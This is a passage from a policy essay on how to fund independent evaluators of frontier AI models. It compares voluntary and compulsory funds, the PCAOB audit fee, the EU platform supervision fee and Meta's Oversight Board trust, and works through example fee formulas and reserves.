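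### Two plans for a fund

In a July 2025 article for Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie argue that AI companies should set up an inspection association before they have a disaster. Their model is the association that more than 20 German business owners founded to inspect steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed someone. That association became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies.

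Each leading developer would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. Companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. A nonprofit would choose and pay the assessors and move them to a different company after a set period. Assessors would have a protected way to report attempts to interfere with their work.

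The fund would be voluntary, so a developer could still leave it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start it by expanding the AI Safety Fund, and cite that fund's outside administrator, the Meridian Institute, as a precedent. But Meridian had already announced its closure when their article came out. Under their formula, a developer that rents its computing power would also pay very little, because it has little capital spending of its own.

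Kalkar and colleagues published a compulsory version in November 2026. A law would make companies pay in advance, and a fund administrator would collect the fees and hire the evaluators. The administrator would sit inside the body that licenses evaluators but have its own governors, and no company or evaluator could be one of them. It would divide the money among five accounts:

- Core verification, which pays for the evaluations themselves.
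- A protected reserve for repeating tests and responding to incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this work.
- Shared methods and new entrants, which pays for training, reusable tests and grants to organisations new to the field.
- Public reporting of combined findings.
- Administration, including security, appeals and financial audits.

Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting test plans. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would reject any plan that was technically weak or insecure before comparing prices. The developer could object to an evaluator if it could document a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but not just because it expected a better result from a different one.

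The administrator would pay in stages. Suppose it hires an evaluator for $1 million to test a model's hacking skills. It might pay $300,000 once the evaluator has collected its data, $400,000 for evidence that others can inspect, and $300,000 for the final assessment. The evaluator earns the same $1 million whether the model completes 11 exercises or 38. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid extra pay for finding more failures, because it might tempt evaluators to count trivial ones.

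Paying evaluators by stages leaves them vulnerable to delays by the developer. If the developer takes three months to hand over its logs, the evaluator can't finish the first stage, and a small nonprofit might run out of cash. Stalling wouldn't save the developer any money, because it has already paid its fee, but the developer might prefer a late report to a bad one. The fund could pay evaluators for the time they spend waiting and treat a finding of "insufficient evidence" as a completed assessment.

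Kalkar and colleagues would also keep the findings from the administrator, so that it can't favour evaluators whose conclusions it likes. That seems sensible for routine payments. But the administrator is also supposed to release reserve money when a risk or weak evidence justifies another test, and it can't judge that without knowing what the first test found. The licensing body, which would receive the full findings, would probably have to request the reserve money.

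The plan's four writers all work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, including Humane Intelligence and Civitaas Insights. They argue that evaluation should cover AI use in places such as schools and workplaces, as well as catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Two of them run a project on testing AI in real-world use, the kind of work the account for shared methods might support. The writers have a financial interest in a fund like this, though their plan would also require evaluators to bid competitively and undergo regular quality checks.

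### What the developers have said

Anthropic has come closest to endorsing a common fund. On 18 September, it acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the company said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces this position to a policy framework that Anthropic published in June.

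In October, Anthropic showed some members of Congress a draft bill based on that framework. Under the bill, developers could still pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic propone una legge sulla sicurezza dell'AI*. More than 100 AI researchers had asked for the same condition in an open letter in September. That condition wouldn't stop a developer from replacing an evaluator after a bad report.

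The draft bill is consistent with Anthropic's statement about the long term, but if Congress allows direct payment, companies will have little reason to set up a pool. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also rules out evaluators that depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is probably large enough to take Anthropic's money without depending on it, but a nonprofit with ten employees would have much more trouble meeting that standard if it took the same fee.

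OpenAI supports the licensing of evaluators in the FRONTIER Act. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, met one of the bill's sponsors to say so, according to CNBC. Since the bill lets developers pay for their own compliance audits, supporting it doesn't commit OpenAI to a common fund. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reported that Google called in June for audits of frontier models under government oversight. In July, Demis Hassabis proposed that industry provide most of the money for a testing body. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

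Koivula and Tlaie's plan depends on these companies agreeing on a formula and continuing to pay, while a compulsory fee needs a majority in Congress, where the companies also have influence.

### The fee that pays for America's audit regulator

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation that inspects auditors' work. It gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers.

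The PCAOB divides the listed companies' part of the bill in proportion to their average market value over the previous year:

$$\text{company's fee} = \text{total fee} \times \frac{\text{company's market value}}{\text{market value of all paying companies}}$$

For 2026 the total fee for listed companies is $280.3 million. If the companies that pay were worth $60 trillion in total, one worth $60 billion would pay about $280,000. Ordinary companies worth less than $75 million pay nothing, and investment funds pay at a lower rate.

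A company that doesn't pay faces legal action, but it will usually have a problem with its auditor first. Listed companies need a clean opinion on their accounts, and under the PCAOB's rules an auditor generally can't sign one while the company owes an overdue fee. An AI law could similarly bar evaluators from completing a developer's compulsory assessment until the developer has paid its fee.

The market-value formula would be harder to copy, because an AI developer that isn't listed has no daily share price. Companies also still choose and pay their own auditors, and the PCAOB's fee covers only the cost of checking those auditors. The PCAOB is therefore a good precedent for collecting money but a weak one for hiring evaluators. The Gujarat experiment, in which a central pool paid the auditors, provides better evidence on hiring.

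#### The attempts to abolish and shrink it

No company can close the PCAOB by refusing to pay, but the government can abolish it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Senate dropped that part after its parliamentarian advised that it broke the rules for budget bills. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left in July, reportedly after the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, asked her to resign.

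The SEC appoints the board's members and must approve its budget and fee every year. In December 2025, after pressure from the SEC, the board cut its budget for 2026 by 9.4%, from $399.7 million to $362.1 million. It also cut its chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%. The next month, the SEC approved the budget and a total fee of $306.0 million, according to Accounting Today's *SEC OKs slimmer budget and salaries for PCAOB*. The fee was 18.4% lower than the year before, as Accounting Today reported in December.

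Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, called the budget "an initial step in refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission". Auditor Liability Bulletin's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes him saying that the fee "functions as a tax". He has a point, since companies cannot choose whether to pay, so somebody should check that the board isn't wasting their money. Board member Kara Stein defended the old salaries. The 2002 law allows the PCAOB to match private-sector pay, and according to Thomson Reuters she called that provision essential to regulating a complex profession. An AI evaluation body would also need to be free to match private-sector pay, since developers pay their staff far more than governments do.

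Federal budget rules also apply to the PCAOB, even though its money comes from companies. Thomson Reuters reports that the White House budget office subjected it to sequestration, an automatic cut that requires it to hold back 5.7% of its 2026 budget, or $20.6 million. The effect was small this time because the board could use $22.8 million it had held back the year before. But for an AI fund to spend everything it collects, Congress would need to exempt it explicitly.

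Even after these cuts, the PCAOB's budget is about 36 times CAISI's regular allocation. A levy can raise much more than Congress has given its AI testers. The SEC's influence shows the danger of letting one government body approve a fund's budget each year, especially if that body can also replace the people who run it.

### Europe's fee on large platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU for the cost of supervising them. It estimates the total cost for the year and divides it among the services according to their number of EU users. But no company has to pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide after-tax profit for the previous year.

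Suppose supervision costs €20 million and there are three platforms.

| Platform | EU users | Fee by users alone | Net income | Most it can owe | Fee it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 million | €10 million | €30 billion | €15 million | €13.3 million |
| B | 100 million | €5 million | €20 billion | €10 million | €6.7 million |
| C | 100 million | €5 million | A loss | €0 | €0 |

Platform C has as many users as B and needs as much supervision, but it pays nothing because the fee is capped at 0.05% of profit and C made no profit. The Commission divides C's €5 million share between A and B in proportion to their users. Meta, which made large profits, complained that this system left some companies paying a disproportionate amount and others paying nothing.

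The cap has a reasonable purpose. Wikipedia is on the Commission's list of very large platforms, and a charity could struggle to afford a fee based only on audience size. But companies can choose to keep their profits low. A developer that takes in $60 billion and spends $65 billion, much of it on training more powerful models, loses $5 billion. Under the European cap it would pay nothing, possibly in the year when evaluators had the most to check.

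The cap would also be far too low for a large AI fund. To raise $200 million a year, the developers would need combined annual profits of at least

$$\frac{\$200\text{ million}}{0.0005} = \$400\text{ billion}$$

If only one developer made a profit, and that profit was $8 billion, the fund would get $4 million, or 2% of what it needed. An AI levy should therefore use a cap based on revenue, or exempt small companies and charities directly.

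Meta and TikTok both challenged their first fees in court. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions setting those fees, because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the decisions rather than in a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The court left the fees in effect for up to a year to give the Commission time to fix the mistake, so the companies didn't get their money back straight away.

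The Commission lost because of how it had adopted the counting method, but it kept its power to charge a fee. An AI levy could face a similar challenge if the law charges for "training compute" or "AI revenue" without defining either, because the largest payers would have an incentive to contest the definition an official later chooses. The fund would also need enough savings to survive the lawsuit.

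### A fund of $200 million a year

Consider a fund that needs $200 million a year from three developers with revenues of $60 billion, $60 billion and $30 billion. It would charge

$$\frac{\$200\text{ million}}{\$150\text{ billion}} \approx 0.13\%$$

of revenue. The two larger developers would pay $80 million each and the smallest $40 million.

If payment is voluntary and one of the larger developers leaves, the fund loses 40% of its income. The International Accord, under which clothing brands pay fees on a sliding scale to make garment factories safer, has the same weakness. Kalkar and colleagues cite it as a model for setting fees but point out that it depends on brands choosing to sign.

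A reserve of $300 million would buy time. It would replace one large developer's payments for almost four years:

$$\frac{\$300\text{ million}}{\$80\text{ million a year}} = 3.75\text{ years}$$

If all three companies stopped paying, the reserve would cover the full budget for 18 months. That might be long enough for a court to order them to pay, or for evaluators to finish their current work and look for donors. The reserve wouldn't fund evaluation for long if all three had left for good.

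Under a compulsory levy, a developer can't stop paying because it dislikes a report. If one of the larger developers went bankrupt, the fund could raise its rate to about 0.22% the next year, and the remaining two would pay about $133 million and $67 million. They would surely complain, but both sums would still be small compared with their revenue.

The fund could build its reserve without charging extra, because it couldn't sensibly spend $200 million in its first year. At $400,000 per evaluator, including computing and office costs, that would pay for 500 people, more than ten times METR's full-time staff. If the fund collected $200 million a year and spent $80 million, $100 million and $120 million in its first three years, as evaluators hired and trained people, it would save the whole $300 million.

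Developers would object to paying for evaluations that hadn't happened yet. The law could address this objection by capping the reserve at 18 months' spending and using anything above that to reduce the next year's fees. It should also specify who gets the money if the fund closes. If the developers got it back, they would have a reason to lobby for closure.

### What to charge for

A levy could instead depend on the computing power each developer uses for training or the number of models it releases. The choice greatly affects who pays. Suppose the three developers are as follows, with training measured in units of 10²⁶ calculations.

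| Developer | Revenue | Training | New models | Fee by revenue | Fee by training | Fee by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | 5 | 2 | $80 million | $50 million | $40 million |
| B | $60 billion | 10 | 4 | $80 million | $100 million | $80 million |
| C | $30 billion | 5 | 4 | $40 million | $50 million | $80 million |

A fee based on revenue would be the easiest to check, because auditors already examine revenue, and it would roughly track what a developer can afford. But lawmakers would have to decide which revenue counts. If they included everything a company sells, fees on Google's advertising revenue would pay for much of AI evaluation. If they included only AI revenue, a company could lower its fee by selling an AI assistant as part of an office software package and attributing most of the price to the rest of the package. A start-up with a dangerous model but no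 sales would pay nothing under either definition.

Training compute is more closely tied to risk, and the June draft in Congress already uses it to decide which developers to cover. If the fee were based on compute, the fund would have to rely on developers' own records or have someone inspect them. Developers would also learn to build more capable models with less compute. Unless the fund kept raising its rate, their fees would then shrink even though their models were no safer.

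Charging per model matches the evaluators' workload better than the other two options. But a developer could avoid a fee by calling a new model an update, and might delay splitting a general model into several safer, specialised ones.

A mixture would avoid the worst of these problems. Suppose the fund charges $5 million for testing each of the ten models and divides the other $150 million by revenue. A would pay $70 million, B $80 million and C $50 million. Gaming the count would then save a developer only $5 million each time. US drug companies already pay the FDA in a similar way, with a fee for an application to sell a new drug and yearly fees for drugs on the market. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest fees based on the expected amount of work, with a sliding scale by company size.

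### The Oversight Board's trust

Meta uses a different method to protect the Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals against Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta put the money into an irrevocable trust, so the company can't take the money back if the Board rules against it. The trust initially received $130 million over six years, according to Kalkar and colleagues, averaging about $22 million a year. Board members have their contracts with the trust's own company. A separate group of trustees, who serve fixed terms, must agree before anyone can end one of those contracts.

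These terms protect a Board member who makes an unpopular decision this year better than most evaluators' contracts would. But the Board relies on Meta to add money to the trust. Meta announced more funding in May 2026. It could have declined without breaking any promise about the original money, and the Board would eventually have closed. Meta is therefore a pivotal funder even though it can't take back what it has already given.

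An AI fund could combine a trust with a levy. The law would require developers to pay every year, and the trust would own the money as soon as it arrived, so a developer could not take back past payments or refuse to make new ones. The trust might also make it harder for a government to take the reserve, depending on how the law defined the trust.

### Objections to a levy

A cost of $200 million a year is small by developers' standards, though it will probably be their first complaint. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each. Customers would bear some of the fee through higher prices, but at 0.13% of revenue, the fee would add less than three cents to a $20 subscription even if a developer passed on the whole amount.

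Being evaluated could cost a smaller company much more than a fee based on revenue. At 0.13%, a company with revenue of $20 million would owe about $27,000, while a compulsory test might cost it $5 million. A fund could pay for that test and exempt the company from the fee as well, much as the FDA waives the application fee for a small company's first drug. The levy should apply only to revenue above the exemption threshold. Otherwise, one extra dollar of sales could leave a company owing a fee on all its revenue, and companies just below the threshold might try to stay there.

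Developers could also influence the administrator without paying it directly. Kalkar and colleagues would let companies give technical advice on what each evaluation should require. A developer could persuade the committee that every evaluator of its models needs experience with its internal software, when the only two evaluators with that experience have a long, friendly relationship with the company. It could do this without bribing anyone or breaking a rule. Publishing all the advice would help outsiders notice such requirements, and a waiting period could stop committee members from going straight to jobs at a developer.

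A common fund could also become too powerful. If it pays for most evaluations, it would be a pivotal funder for the whole field, and an evaluator that criticises the fund's methods may find it hard to get work. Ending an evaluator's dependence on Anthropic wouldn't help much if the evaluator then depended just as heavily on a committee of seven people. This is the strongest argument against putting all the money in one place.

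Some of that dependence is unavoidable, but donors and governments can keep paying for other work. An evaluator that loses a contract from the fund could then still publish a critical study with a foundation's money. Mixed funding might also make evaluators harder to dismiss as partisan. METR refuses company money, but David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, and other critics still doubt that it is independent, because it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. The fund could also publish its reasons for rejecting a bid and let evaluators appeal to someone outside the committee.

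Political interference is harder to prevent. An administration that disliked the findings could appoint a friendly administrator, approve a tiny budget or ask Congress to repeal the fee. The plan from Kalkar and colleagues is especially vulnerable because the body that licenses evaluators would also house the fund, so a government that controlled that body could threaten an evaluator's licence and income at the same time. Separate governors for the fund would help only if the government couldn't replace them too.

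Congress could reduce the risk by setting the fee in law for five years at a time, so that no official had to approve it each January. It could also have several bodies appoint the fund's governors and limit the grounds for removing them. An annual public audit would still let people check for waste, but a badly run fund would be harder to fix. Some of the people who want to shrink the PCAOB sincerely believe that it spends too much.

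Congress could repeal the law under any design, though a repeal would take a public vote. If the law let evaluators finish work they had begun, the reserve would pay them for up to 18 months after a repeal. The fund also can't make a developer open its systems. Unless a law gives evaluators access, they could still have to test many models from the outside, after release, even if the fund collected $200 million a year.
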